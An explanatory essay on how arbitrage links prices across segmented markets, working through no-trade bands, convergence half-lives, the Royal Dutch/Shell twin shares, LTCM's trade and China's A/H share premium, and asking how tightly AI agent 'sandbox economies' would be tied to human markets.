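# How arbitrage links prices across separated markets, and whether it would link AI agent economies to human ones

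## What price linkage is, and what a sandbox economy for AI agents is

Price linkage is the tendency of a thing's price in one market to follow its price in another. An ounce of gold costs about the same in London as in Zurich, because a trader who saw a difference could buy in the cheaper city and sell in the other. Laws, fees or technical barriers separate some markets. Economists call these markets segmented, and their prices tend to converge slowly, only partly, or not at all.

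AI agents may soon provide a new case of separated markets. These are programs that pursue a goal for a user and act with little supervision, and they have begun to buy, sell and negotiate with one another. If some of that trade takes place in markets of their own, prices there may or may not follow prices outside. If the two were tightly linked, trouble among the agents could reach people who never dealt with them. If they weren't linked at all, the agents would be acting on prices that have little to do with what everyone else pays. Most of the evidence on separated markets comes from human ones, such as those for one company's shares listed in two countries, bitcoin in South Korea, or the currencies of online games.

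### Sandbox economies and permeability

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind introduce the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. In one of their scenarios, two personal assistants working for different users try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way in return for a payment in an agent currency, which it can spend on a request its own user cares about more. The payment stays inside the sandbox, but people outside it also want the room and would pay for it in ordinary money.

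Tomašev and colleagues classify sandbox economies by origin and permeability. A sandbox is intentional if somebody builds it on purpose, for instance to run safe experiments, and spontaneous if it grows out of many separate decisions to adopt agents. Its permeability is the extent to which developments inside and outside can influence each other. A spontaneous and fully permeable sandbox amounts to AI agents taking part in the existing human economy. Tomašev and colleagues write that a fully impermeable one "would be useless", since agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses for their work to have any value. Any sandbox worth running therefore has points of contact with the outside, and any link between prices inside and outside must work through them.

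They want a boundary mainly because of contagion, in which a crisis in the sandbox sparks one in the human economy. Guardrails, partly separated markets and perhaps a special currency for agents could lower the risk. They nonetheless expect a vast and probably permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless something changes, because permeability results from people's collective choices and no single actor controls it. They also call permeability a "controllable design variable", which is consistent with this only if many parties can coordinate to control it. Coordination is hard when each of them can earn money by crossing the boundary.

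Permeability in this sense includes lost jobs and fraud as well as prices. The definition gives no unit of measurement, but prices can be used to quantify one part of it.

### Arbitrage and the no-trade band

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, to profit from the difference. The law of one price is the claim that arbitrage makes identical things sell at the same price everywhere, after converting prices to a single currency and allowing for the cost of moving between markets. In *The Law of One Price in Financial Markets*, Lamont and Thaler (2003) propose it as the second law of economics, after supply and demand, though most of their article is about violations of it.

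Their simplest example of a violation is aspirin. Suppose Bayer aspirin and a shop's own brand are the same product, but Bayer costs twice as much because some buyers wrongly believe it is better. A trader cannot legally repackage the cheaper pills in Bayer bottles, because Bayer owns the trademark. The trader also has no practical way to sell Bayer aspirin short, which would mean borrowing bottles, selling them, and buying replacements later, hopefully at a lower price. Prices equalize only if someone can turn the cheaper product into the more expensive one, so this gap can last for years.

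A stylised example shows what this ability does at the edge of a sandbox. The good is an hour of GPU time, meaning an hour's rental of a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Outside the sandbox it costs $2.00. Inside, agents pay in credits, and 100 credits exchange for $1 in either direction. Moving an hour across the boundary, either way, costs $0.10, which covers fees and the technical work. One day the inside price stands at 230 credits, or $2.30. A trader with access to both markets can then do the following:

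1. Rent an hour from an outside provider for $2.00.
2. Pay $0.10 to make that hour available to agents inside.
3. Sell it there for 230 credits.
4. Exchange the credits for $2.30 and keep the $0.20 that remains.

The order of the steps matters less than usual, but the timing matters more because nobody can store GPU time. The trader has to deliver the same hour it bought. If the sandbox's operator refused to turn credits back into dollars at the last step, the trader would be left with 230 credits, worth only what they could buy inside the sandbox.

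Repeating the trade shrinks the profit. Chicago Booth's *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* describes an investor who buys gold at $100 in London and sells it at $150 in New York, which raises the price in London and lowers it in New York. Traders who buy GPU time outside the sandbox and sell it inside likewise add to demand outside and supply inside. How far each price moves depends on the size of each market. A few hundred extra hours could sharply lower the price in a small sandbox without changing the world rental price.

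If the outside price stays at $2.00, importing stops being profitable when the inside price reaches 210 credits, because an imported hour costs $2.10. If the inside price were 170 credits, a trader could buy an hour inside for $1.70, pay $0.10 to bring it out, and sell it for $2.00, again keeping $0.20. Traders would keep doing this until the inside price rose to 190 credits. At 195 credits, the same trade would lose $0.05. Between $1.90 and $2.10, a range called the no-trade band, neither importing nor exporting is profitable, so arbitrage doesn't move the inside price.

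The Swedish economist Eli Heckscher wrote about this idea in 1916, using the term "commodity points". He based the term on the gold points of the gold standard, the exchange rates beyond which shipping gold between countries was profitable. In *Nonlinear Aspects of Goods-Market Arbitrage and Adjustment* (1997), Obstfeld and Taylor estimated such bands from consumer prices in 32 cities and countries, using the United States as the benchmark. On average across all locations, the edges of the band were 7.1 to 9.8 percent from parity, depending on the type of goods.

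They also explain why a band can be wider than the cost of shipping. A trader who must first spend money on a distribution network will hold back if the price gap might vanish before the investment pays off. Estimated bands were wider where exchange rates were more volatile. The GPU example leaves out this upfront investment. A firm that had to build and certify a connection to the sandbox before its first trade might ignore a gap of $0.20, and would be even more cautious if the credit's dollar value floated.

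The example also uses a single outside price, whereas real measures of that price differ. In mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual transactions put an hour on Nvidia's H100 chip at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, about 29 percent higher. An inside price of $3.00 would be a 9 percent premium to the transaction index but a 15 percent discount to the advertised rate. CF Benchmarks, a company that publishes price indices, notes that no single reference price for renting this capacity is widely established. Futures contracts might help to establish one. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) set out plans for contracts of 730 GPU-hours each, about what one chip supplies in a month. In late October, however, Srinivasan (2026), in *CFTC weighs approach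 to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, reported that exchanges were still preparing to launch and the US regulator was still considering its approach.

### How fast a gap closes

Traders rarely close a price gap immediately. They may lack money, information, or time to arrange delivery, and some gaps last for years even though traders can see them. In a simple model of the usual case, a fixed share k of the part of the gap outside the band disappears in each period. Inside the band, arbitrage doesn't move the price, which drifts with local supply and demand.

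In the GPU example the price of 230 credits lies 20 credits beyond the edge. Let k be 10 percent. After one period the excess is 18 credits and the price 228; after two periods the excess is 16.2 and the price 226.2. After n periods the excess is 20 × (1 − k)^n. The half-life is the time in which half of the excess disappears:

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − k)

With k at 0.10, this gives a half-life of −0.693 / −0.105, or about 6.6 periods. By then the price has fallen to 220 credits, on its way to 210. A period may be a month for furniture or a fraction of a second for software, so a half-life is informative only if the unit of time is known. In real markets new shocks keep arriving, so the rule describes the average path.

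Obstfeld and Taylor used this rule, with random shocks added, to show how badly leaving out the band can distort estimates. They generated 2,000 periods of artificial prices in which 10 percent of the excess closed each period, then fitted the standard model, in which every gap shrinks towards zero at one constant rate. The estimated rate was about 5 percent and the estimated half-life about 13 periods, twice the true figure, because the model combined periods when the gap was outside the band and arbitrage was shrinking it with periods when the gap was inside the band and arbitrage was not. The result was similar for real prices of a broad basket of consumer goods, where the typical estimated half-life was about 17 months without a band and about 8 months with one.

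Averaging prices over time also makes price gaps seem to last longer than they do. Taylor (2000), in *Potential Pitfalls for the Purchasing-Power-Parity Puzzle?*, calculated that a gap with a true half-life of 7 days appears to have a half-life of about 14 days in monthly averages and 59.5 days in annual averages. Recording the price at occasional moments, without averaging, does not have this effect. The formula works for any unit of time, so if the price gap between a sandbox and the outside had a half-life of 7 minutes, averages taken over about six hours would make the half-life look like an hour. Measuring how tightly fast-trading agents link two markets will therefore require prices recorded at roughly the speed the agents trade.

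### Equal prices, and prices that move together

People who call two markets linked may mean that their prices are at the same level or that they move together, and either can be true without the other. The price gap, the percentage by which one price exceeds the other, measures how far apart the levels are. Pass-through, the share of a price change in one market that appears in the other, measures how much the prices move together.

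If a sandbox is always short of GPU time and imports some every day, its price sits at the top of the band, which is the outside price plus the crossing cost. With a crossing cost of $0.10, the inside price is $2.10 when the outside price is $2.00, and it rises to $2.60 when the outside price rises to $2.50. The gap stays at 10 cents, but the whole 50-cent rise passes through. With a crossing cost of $1.00, the same rise takes the inside price from $3.00 to $3.50. Agents inside then pay far more than people outside, but pass-through is still complete. Prices can also stay close with no pass-through at all. If the crossing cost is $0.10 and the inside price rests at 200 credits ($2.00) while the outside price climbs from $1.95 to $2.05, the two prices are never more than five cents apart, so no trade is profitable and none of the change passes through.

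A higher cost of crossing the boundary insulates the sandbox by widening the range within which outside price changes don't affect inside prices. But once trade flows steadily in one direction, a fixed charge raises inside prices without reducing the effect of outside shocks on them.

Prices can also move together without arbitrage, because people in both markets react to the same news. Lamont and Thaler give the example of the Germany Fund, which held German shares and traded in New York. It was a closed-end fund, a company that holds a portfolio of shares and whose own shares trade on an exchange at a price set by buyers and sellers. As the fall of the Communist regime in East Germany became likelier during 1989, both German shares and the fund rose. The fund's price went from about 9 percent below the value of the shares it owned at the start of the year to 100 percent above it by January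 1990, even though a chart of the two rising together would have suggested a close link. By April the premium was back to about zero. The episode is hard to explain because American investors were free to buy German shares directly. Part of the reason may be that traders had difficulty selling the fund short.

Price gaps are usually smaller for American depositary receipts. A receipt is a claim, traded in the United States, on a foreign share that a financial institution holds in trust. If receipts cost more than the share, an intermediary can buy shares abroad, create new receipts and sell them at a profit, which narrows the gap. Where the law blocks this trade, the gap can grow as wide as the Germany Fund's. In March 2000, receipts for the Indian company Infosys traded 136 percent above its shares in Bombay, which Americans were not allowed to buy.

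Correlation alone is therefore weak evidence of arbitrage. The size of the price gap is better evidence, because arbitrage limits it and common news does not. A shock that hits only one side is better still. Suppose a data centre that serves only the sandbox breaks down, and the inside price of a GPU hour jumps to 300 credits. If traders can cross the boundary, they bring in hours from outside until the price is back near 210, and the outside price may rise slightly as they buy. If they can't, the inside price stays high until the data centre is repaired, and the outside price is unaffected. A worldwide chip shortage would be a less clear test, because inside prices could jump on the day a chipmaker announced it even if the operator had closed the boundary to all goods and money, provided the agents expected the shortage to reach their own suppliers.

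## Royal Dutch and Shell: one company, two share prices

The trader in the GPU example could finish within a day because the GPU hour it bought outside was the same one it sold inside. Traders in Royal Dutch and Shell shares could not close a trade that way, because they could not exchange one company's shares for the other's. From 1907 until 2005, Royal Dutch Petroleum in the Netherlands and Shell Transport and Trading in Britain ran one oil business and shared its income, so both companies' shares were claims on the same money. Economists call such pairs twins, or dual-listed companies. This pair became a textbook case because anyone could calculate what one share should cost in terms of the other, and the market price usually differed from that figure.

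### The ratio the agreement implied

Royal Dutch received 60 percent of the group's net cash flow and Shell 40 percent, according to MacKenzie, in *Arbitrage* (2006). If the whole group is worth W, all the Royal Dutch shares together should be worth 0.6W and all the Shell shares 0.4W. Dividing each by its number of shares, N, gives the price ratio:

price of Royal Dutch / price of Shell = (0.6W / N_RD) / (0.4W / N_S) = 1.5 × N_S / N_RD

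The group's total value, W, cancels out of the ratio between the two share prices, so news about oil or the group's profits should move both prices by the same percentage. With made-up share counts of 2 billion for Royal Dutch and 10 billion for Shell, the 60:40 split means one Royal Dutch share should cost as much as 7.5 Shell shares. If it costs as much as 8.25, Royal Dutch is trading at a 10 percent premium.

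The actual ratio strayed far from this. Rosenthal and Young (1990), in *The seemingly anomalous price behavior of Royal Dutch/Shell and Unilever N.V./PLC*, documented gaps throughout the 1980s in this pair and in Unilever, another Anglo-Dutch pair, though they found that trading costs would have prevented simple trading rules from profiting from the gaps. De Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk (2009), in *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies*, used daily prices from January 1980 to October 2002 and found an average deviation from the correct ratio, ignoring direction, of about 10 percent. At the extremes, Royal Dutch was about 30 percent too cheap relative to Shell and about 22 percent too expensive. Deviations in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so the signed average was under 1 percent, which on its own would wrongly suggest that the law of one price held.

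Each share also followed the stock market where it traded most. Froot and Dabora (1998), in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?*, found that a twin's relative price rose when its main market rose, so Royal Dutch tended to gain on Shell when New York rose relative to London. In de Jong and colleagues' data, Royal Dutch tended to gain about 0.35 percent relative to Shell when the Dutch market rose 1 percent, and to lose about 0.5 percent when the London market rose 1 percent.

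Some of this could arise simply because Royal Dutch was a large part of the Dutch index. In *The Characteristics and Trading Behaviour of Dual-Listed Companies* (2003), Bedi, Richards and Tennant of the Reserve Bank of Australia took Royal Dutch out of the index before running the test, and the pattern persisted. They also found the same pattern in three Anglo-Australian pairs. If a claim on outside income were traded mainly by AI agents, its price might likewise move with other prices in the agents' own market.

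Different currencies and trading hours do not seem to explain the price gap between Royal Dutch and Shell. Both companies also had shares trading in New York, in dollars and at the same time of day, and the gap there was almost the same as the gap between Amsterdam and London. Each company's New York price stayed close to its own price at home. De Jong and colleagues cite evidence that gaps between New York and home prices are typically below 1 percent, because traders can exchange a depositary receipt for the share it represents, whereas they could not exchange Royal Dutch shares for Shell shares.

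### Why traders left the gap open

To bet against a premium on Royal Dutch, a trader bought Shell shares and sold borrowed Royal Dutch shares. With $100 on each side and a premium of 10 percent, the trader would make about $10 if the premium disappeared. A fall in the oil price would hardly matter, because the trader would lose on Shell roughly what they gained on Royal Dutch.

However, holding the position costs money. Under the US rules that de Jong and colleagues apply, the trader must put up $100 of its own as collateral. They also assume a fee of 2 percent a year for borrowing the shares, which they consider high for companies this large. At $2 a year, that fee alone would use up the $10 profit if the gap took five years to close.

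The 1907 agreement set no date on which the two share prices had to meet, so a trader had no guarantee of when the gap would close. With a bond, a trader who can hold on until the repayment date will collect the expected difference. When de Jong and colleagues simulated Royal Dutch and Shell trades that stayed open until the gap had nearly closed, the longest lasted almost nine years.

The gap can also widen before it closes. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann described this danger in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990). Noise traders buy and sell on mistaken beliefs, and they may become more mistaken before they become less so. A trader who might have to sell early must worry about this even if the prices are certain to meet eventually. In January 1980 Unilever's Dutch share was about 10 percent too cheap relative to its British one. The gap reached about 32 percent in August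 1981 before shrinking to about 5 percent by May 1983.

A trader with unlimited money could have waited for the gap to close. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) analyses traders who depend on other people's money. The investors who supply it do not understand the trades and judge a trader by recent results, so they withdraw money after losses, when the gap is widest and the expected profit highest. Withdrawing is reasonable because a loss may well be a sign that the trader is incompetent.

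Their model has three periods and a single unit of an asset whose true value is 1. Noise traders are too pessimistic by an amount S, so they spend only 1 − S on the asset. Arbitrageurs, who know the true value, spend some or all of their funds, F. With one unit for sale, the price equals the total spent:

price = 1 − S + money invested by arbitrageurs

The three periods then go as follows:

1. Noise traders are too pessimistic by 0.3. Arbitrageurs invest all of their 0.2, so the price is 0.90 and they hold 22.2 percent of the asset.
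2. The pessimism either vanishes, taking the price to 1, or deepens to 0.4. If it deepens, the arbitrageurs lose money and their investors react.
3. Everybody learns the true value and the price is 1.

The number a describes how investors react when the price falls in period 2. The arbitrageurs' funds fall by a times the percentage fall in the price. If a is 1, the funds shrink only by the investment losses, and if a is above 1, investors also withdraw money. Shleifer and Vishny work out the case where a is 1.2. The other rows below follow from the same equations, with the arbitrageurs fully invested in period 1.

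| Arbitrageurs' money after the loss | Funds in period 2 | Price in period 2 | Share of the asset held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors restore it to 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 25.0% |
| No withdrawals (a = 1) | 0.171 | 0.771 | 22.2% |
| Some withdrawals (a = 1.2) | 0.164 | 0.764 | 21.4% |
| Heavy withdrawals (a = 3) | 0 | 0.600 | 0% |

If investors restored the lost money, the arbitrageurs would buy more of the asset as it became cheaper. When a is 1.2, they sell some of it instead, even though they know it will be worth 1 in the next period. Most of the damage in that row comes from the trading loss itself, and withdrawals lower the price by less than 0.01. Withdrawals matter far more in the last row, where the arbitrageurs have left the market and the price is what it would have been without them. How much the mechanism matters in practice therefore depends on a. Shleifer and Vishny do not estimate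 a, but they cite evidence that investors withdraw money from mutual funds that perform poorly.

Because they fear such a loss, arbitrageurs in this example also keep some money back in period 1 when the chance that the pessimism deepens is above 35 percent. At 50 percent, they invest only 0.174, and that period's price is 0.874 instead of 0.90.

A fund can avoid the trap by forbidding early withdrawals, but Shleifer and Vishny reply that most investors dislike being stuck with a manager who may be bad. Traders who have not lost money can also step in when others have to sell, but Shleifer and Vishny argue that arbitrage is specialised, so few outsiders have both the knowledge and the reputation to take over in a crisis. They add that lenders may demand their money back even sooner than investors.

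### Long-Term Capital Management's trade

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) began trading in 1994 and had $6.7 billion of capital by August 1997. It required investors to leave their money in for at least three years. In 1997 Royal Dutch traded about 8 percent above the correct ratio to Shell, so LTCM bought Shell and sold Royal Dutch short. Roger Lowenstein's history of the fund, *When Genius Failed* (2000), puts the position at $2.3 billion, half of it long and half short.

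According to MacKenzie, the cheaper Shell shares had a slightly higher dividend yield, but the difference didn't cover the cost of financing the trade, so LTCM would lose money if the price gap stayed the same. LTCM expected the gap to shrink because a coming change in British tax law would remove much of the reason for Shell's lower price.

The premium started to rise in early 1998, for reasons that remain unclear. On 17 August Russia defaulted on its rouble debt. Arbitrageurs who lost money there sold other positions, including many that LTCM also held, and the Royal Dutch premium at times exceeded 17 percent. On a position of the size Lowenstein gives, the move from 8 to 17 percent would have cost about $100 million. The fund could afford that loss, and about two-thirds of its losses came from two kinds of trade unconnected with Shell. But nearly everything it owned was losing money at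 once, and it lost 44 percent of its capital in August alone.

On 2 September LTCM's head, John Meriwether, wrote to investors that the opportunities were among the best the fund had ever seen, and invited them to put in more money. The reasoning behind the trade supported this, because the fund would make about twice as much if a 17 percent premium closed as it would from an 8 percent one. The letter was on the internet within minutes, and traders took it as a sign that the fund might fail.

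The three-year rule kept investors from leaving, but it did not stop the banks on the other side of LTCM's trades from demanding collateral whenever prices moved against the fund. Few people were trading by then, so a bank could choose among many plausible prices, and it had reason to choose one that brought in more collateral before LTCM failed. Much of MacKenzie's evidence for this comes from the fund's partners, who had an interest in blaming others, but he also quotes a banker from the other side who described doing this with stock-index options.

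Later that month fourteen banks put in $3.6 billion and took 90 percent of the fund. According to Lowenstein, the premium was about 22 percent when LTCM closed the Royal Dutch trade. The banks had sold the whole portfolio by December 1999. The premium disappeared in the spring of 2001, so a trader who entered at 8 percent and could hold the position for about four years would have made money.

### Returns and risks across twelve pairs

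One fund's bad year is weak evidence about arbitrage in general. De Jong and colleagues simulated the same kind of trade in twelve twin pairs between 1980 and 2002, after commissions, borrowing fees and collateral rules. In their main version a trader enters when a gap exceeds 10 percent and leaves when it falls below 5 percent. They varied the longest time a trade could stay open:

| Time limit | Trades | Trades that lost money | Average return per month |
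|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 288 | 140 | 0.43% |
| 3 months | 184 | 57 | 1.06% |
| 12 months | 127 | 11 | 1.18% |
| None | 112 | 0 | 1.24% |

With a limit of one month, almost half the trades lost money, and the worst lost more than 23 percent of the trader's capital. Without a limit, no trades lost money, partly because the simulation counted only completed trades, and these were complete only once the gap had narrowed. Even so, ten of those 112 traders would have had to sell part of their position before the gap narrowed to meet demands for collateral.

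The version with a 12-month limit earned almost 9 percent a year after adjusting for market risk. But its returns swung by about 31 percent a year, against 23 percent for the US stock market, even though each trade was meant to be hedged. Spreading money over several pairs would have given limited protection, because the gaps in Royal Dutch/Shell and Unilever had a correlation of 0.86. A trader who lost on one would usually have been losing on the other.

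Royal Dutch and Shell were among the less profitable pairs. The same rule produced 15 trades over nearly 23 years, with an average return of about 0.5 percent a month. Five of those trades reached the 12-month limit with the price gap still open.

### What closed the gap

The premium had vanished in 2001 without any change to the agreement, but nothing prevented it from returning. On 28 October 2004 the companies announced that they would merge their shares, and separate trading ended on 20 July 2005. With a single parent company, there was no longer a fixed ratio for share prices to depart from.

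De Jong and colleagues studied six earlier mergers among their twelve pairs, though not this one. When the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia announced that it would unify its shares, a gap of about 9 percent almost disappeared in a day. The gap at the Swiss-British insurer Zürich fell from about 8 percent to under half a percent in two days. At ABB, a Swiss-Swedish engineering group, about half of a 12 percent gap remained after the first day, which fits the larger cash payment due to one group of shareholders. Between announcement and merger, the 10 percent rule would have triggered only one trade across all six pairs.

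They conclude that arbitrageurs had stayed away because they didn't know when the gap would close. The gap closed quickly, which fits that explanation, since capital was clearly available once there was an end date. But a merger also ends any difference in how the two shares are taxed or which index they belong to, so the gap would have closed on the same news even if such differences had justified it all along.

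### Tax, liquidity and index membership

Dividend tax is the most plausible of these differences. According to Fortune (2021), Shell proposed in 2021 to issue its shares only through Britain mainly because Britain has no equivalent of the Dutch dividend tax. Froot and Dabora examined six explanations for the behaviour of twin shares, including voting rights, currency movements and the timing of dividends. Only tax differences between investors could explain some of the behaviour, though not all of it.

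If tax drove the price gap, the gap should have moved when dividends were paid or tax rules changed. De Jong and colleagues looked at 34 occasions when both twins in a pair passed their dividend date on the same day, and found a significant change in the gap on only one. Britain's abolition of Advance Corporation Tax, arguably the most important tax change of the period, had no significant effect either. A fixed tax advantage might justify a steady premium of a few percent, but it could hardly explain a swing from 30 percent too cheap to 22 percent too expensive.

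The evidence on liquidity is thinner. Both shares were large and easy to trade, but Royal Dutch was the easier of the two, and MacKenzie considers it unclear how much of its premium this explains. Index membership probably does affect prices, since funds that track an index have to sell a share that leaves it, whatever they think of its price. Some weeks after Dexia's announcement, its French share left the CAC 40, the main Paris index, and became cheap relative to the Belgian share for a while, even though a merger was coming.

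Fixed differences are a better explanation where a gap never changes direction. The Australian shares of the mining company BHP Billiton cost more than its British ones on every day that de Jong and colleagues studied them, though that was only 15 months. Rio Tinto, another miner with shares in Sydney and London, had the smallest average gap of the twelve pairs between 1995 and 2002, about 4 percent, and sometimes one share was more expensive and sometimes the other. Rio Tinto kept its two shares many years longer than Royal Dutch and Shell did. In 2025, when the Sydney shares were trading well above the London ones, the investment firm Palliser Capital asked shareholders to back an independent review of whether to unify them. The shareholders voted against it.

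## China's A shares and H shares

Two shares of the same company can also sell at very different prices. Chinese companies' A shares trade in yuan in Shanghai or Shenzhen, while their H shares trade in Hong Kong dollars in Hong Kong. By October 2026, 209 companies had both, according to 证券时报's *双向奔赴”成亮眼风景线 A+H板块年内扩至209家*. A company's A and H shares carry the same votes and receive the same dividend, so they should cost the same when priced in the same currency. But on 6 November 2026, A shares cost 29.58 percent more than H shares on average, according to 东方财富网's *AH股溢价走阔 两地定价逻辑分化* (2026).

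Traders can't remove this gap by buying H shares and delivering them as A shares. Companies issue the two separately, and no bank exchanges one for the other the way banks exchange depositary receipts for the underlying shares. A trader who buys an H share in Hong Kong can sell it only there.

### How Stock Connect works

For a long time few investors could even buy both. Foreigners could reach A shares only through licensed institutions and funds, and Chinese residents had similarly narrow routes abroad. Stock Connect, which opened between Shanghai and Hong Kong on 17 November 2014 and added Shenzhen in December 2016, lets investors on each side trade many of the shares on the other. A "southbound" purchase, from the mainland to Hong Kong, works like this:

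1. An investor in Shanghai orders H shares through a Chinese broker and pays in yuan. Individuals need at least 500,000 yuan in their accounts, according to a 2018 guide from HKEX, the company that runs the Hong Kong exchange.
2. The Shanghai exchange passes the order on to Hong Kong. The purchase counts towards a daily limit of 42 billion yuan.
3. The clearing houses, which settle trades for the exchanges, convert the currency and pay the seller.
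4. When the investor later sells, the money comes back to the mainland account in yuan. The investor can't leave it in Hong Kong or spend it there on anything else.

Because of this closed loop, Chinese residents can own H shares but can't use them to get around the limits on taking money abroad. Hong Kong and overseas investors likewise buy A shares "northbound", and their money returns to Hong Kong when they sell. Charlton explains in *Speech by Ms. Julia Charlton at the Seminar China-Hong Kong Stock Connect* that a Hong Kong clearing company holds these A shares in its own name, but the investors are the beneficial owners.

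HKEX's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) set out the remaining conditions. Northbound purchases minus sales are limited to 52 billion yuan a day on each mainland exchange. Investors can always sell, but if the limit is reached during normal trading, they cannot place new buy orders until the next day. Only professional institutions may use the northbound route to buy shares on ChiNext and the STAR Market, the boards in Shenzhen and Shanghai for younger technology companies. Mainland investors may not use it to buy any A shares.

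The limits once constrained trading. On the first morning, investors used 57 percent of the northbound allowance within seven minutes (Kashyap, *Hong Kong*, 2016). That allowance was 13 billion yuan, a quarter of today's. There was also a total limit of 300 billion yuan, which the authorities abolished in 2016.

### Choosing the cheaper share

Suppose a company's A share costs 13 yuan and its H share costs the equivalent of 10. A mainland investor can sell 1,000 A shares through one account and use the proceeds to buy 1,300 H shares through another, which increases the investor's claim on the company's profits by 30 percent. If enough investors did this, the two prices would converge.

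Dividend tax removes most of the benefit of switching from A shares to H shares. Under rules from 2014 and 2015, mainland individuals pay 20 percent on H-share dividends received through Stock Connect, but nothing on A-share dividends if they hold the shares for more than a year. If an investor swaps 1,000 A shares for 1,300 H shares and each share pays a dividend of 1 yuan, annual income after tax rises from 1,000 yuan to 1,300 × 0.80 = 1,040 yuan, a gain of only 4 percent. At an A-share premium of 25 percent the gain is zero, so the tax creates a no-trade band up to that premium for these long-term investors. Foreign investors usually pay 10 percent on either share, so the tax gives them no reason to prefer A shares.

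An investor who switches also still bears the risk of owning the company's shares. A trader who wants only the 3 yuan must buy the H share and sell a borrowed A share. This is the same kind of bet that traders made in Royal Dutch and Shell, and again there is no date on which the prices must meet. If the A share rises to 16 yuan while the H share stays at 10, the trader loses 3 yuan.

Such moves are common. On 1 December 2026 the A share of Nations Technologies, a chip designer, cost 297 percent more than its H share, and that premium was about 61 percentage points above the average of the previous 30 days, according to 中金在线's *智通AH统计|12月1日* (2026). The ratio of the A-share price to the H-share price was therefore 18 percent higher than it would have been at the average premium.

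Short-sale rules make the trade even harder. Northbound investors can short A shares only if the borrowed shares are in their account before trading starts, and only at or above the last traded price. A loan of shares for shorting can last at most one calendar month. Together, northbound investors can short no more than 1 percent of their combined holding in a company in one day, or 5 percent over ten trading days. HKEX also notes that investors cannot sell an A share on the day they buy it.

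So Stock Connect let many investors choose which market to buy in, but nobody could move a share from one market to the other. A sandbox economy could work the same way if its operator let people and agents buy the same service on either side but tied each purchase to the market where it was made. Some buyers would choose the cheaper side, but nobody could move the service across as the trader in the GPU example did.

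### The average premium since Stock Connect opened

The Hang Seng AH Premium Index tracks the average gap between A-share and H-share prices, giving larger companies more weight. At 100 the prices are equal on average, and at 130 A shares cost 30 percent more. WatersTechnology's *New HS Indexes Track China-HK Disparities* was written when the index was new and only 45 companies had both kinds of share. It reports that A shares moved between a 15 percent discount and a 58 percent premium within 18 months.

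For much of 2014 the index was below 100, so A shares were slightly cheaper on average. It rose steeply after Stock Connect opened, though one might have expected the link to keep it near 100, and it has not returned to that level since. Ao reports in *Premium for mainland China shares erodes* that it reached 157.89 in February 2024. It then fell to 113.56 in February 2026, climbed to 134.26 on 27 October, and closed at 129.58 on 6 November.

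Mainland buying in Hong Kong probably explains part of the gap's long fall. *A+H上市持续扩容 港股市场结构性投资机会凸显* (朱, 2026) reports that southbound investors' share of Hong Kong's turnover rose from 18.3 percent in 2024 to 24.2 percent in 2025 and was about 30 percent by late November 2026, when they held about 13 percent of the market's tradable value. Southbound investors also sold as the gap widened again. In October 2026 they sold HK$28 billion more than they bought, the largest monthly outflow of the year. Bi Mengran, a researcher at a fund company, told 东方财富网 that these sales amplified a fall in Hong Kong but did not start it.

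The index can also fall without any pair of prices converging, because adding a large company with a small premium lowers the average. GMT8 Press' *The Hang Seng AH Premium Index hits more than a 6-year low* (2025) attributes part of the decline in 2025 to new listings. In the first nine months of 2026, another 38 companies with A shares listed in Hong Kong, twice as many as in all of 2025.

### Whether the link widened the gap

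Liu and Tang (2026), in *Market Efficiency and the Heterogeneous Impact of Financial Liberalization*, test whether opening the link raised the premium. They follow 67 Shanghai-listed companies that also had H shares, month by month from January 2011 to May 2019. The average premium was 68 percent and the median 46 percent. Both are far above the index because each company counts equally, and small companies tend to have larger gaps. Their model is, in outline:

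premium this month = 0.694 × premium last month + 0.184 × link + other factors

"Link" is 0 before Stock Connect opened and 1 afterwards. The other factors include how heavily the shares trade, the company's size, state ownership, the numbers of tradable A and H shares, and interest rates in each market. Liu and Tang call the result an 18.4 percent increase, but they measure the premium as a share of the H price, so the increase is 18.4 percentage points, for example from 46 to about 64 percent. The announcement of Stock Connect in April 2014 had no significant effect.

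The effect also depended on how cheaply investors could trade the two shares. Liu and Tang measure this by the estimated spread between buying and selling prices. From their estimates, the effect of the link on a company's premium is:

effect = −0.490 + 45.9 × spread

At the average spread of 1.5 percent, the link raises the premium by about 20 points. The effect is zero at a spread of 1.07 percent, and at lower spreads the premium falls. This could help explain why Chan and Kwok found in 2016 that the link had widened the price gap, while Fan and Wang found in 2017 that the gap had narrowed as a result of the link.

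The link itself probably did not cause the 18.4 points, though. It opened for all the companies at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. The model also has a separate term for each calendar year, and "link" changes within a year only in 2014. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how the last weeks of 2014 differed from the rest of that year. Mainland share prices were rising very fast in those weeks, and a boom among mainland investors would have raised A shares relative to H shares with or without Stock Connect. The safer conclusion is that the link was too weak to stop the gap from widening.

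### The reversal of 2026

At the close on 5 June 2026, seven companies' A shares cost less than their H shares, according to 上海证券报's *全球资本重构中国核心资产定价逻辑 硬科技H股对A股溢价频现* (2026). The widest of these gaps was at CATL, which makes batteries for electric cars. Its A share cost 34.85 percent less than its H share, which means the H share cost 53.5 percent more than the A share, because a discount of d on one share is a premium of d / (1 − d) on the other.

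| Company and date in 2026 | A share compared with H share | H share compared with A share |
|---|---|---|
| CATL, 5 June | −34.85% | +53.5% |
| Montage Technology, 5 June | −25.39% | +34.0% |
| GigaDevice, 5 June | −22.42% | +28.9% |
| CATL, 1 December | −19.90% | +24.8% |
| Northeast Electric, 1 December | +1,351.61% | −93.1% |

Unlike a discount, which cannot exceed 100 percent, a premium has no upper limit. Northeast Electric's A share closed at 2.25 yuan on 1 December and its H share at HK$0.186, so the A share cost more than 14 times as much. Two other small companies, Chenming Paper and Zhejiang Shibao, had premiums above 400 percent. GigaDevice had returned to the usual pattern by then, with its A share 8.7 percent more expensive than its H share.

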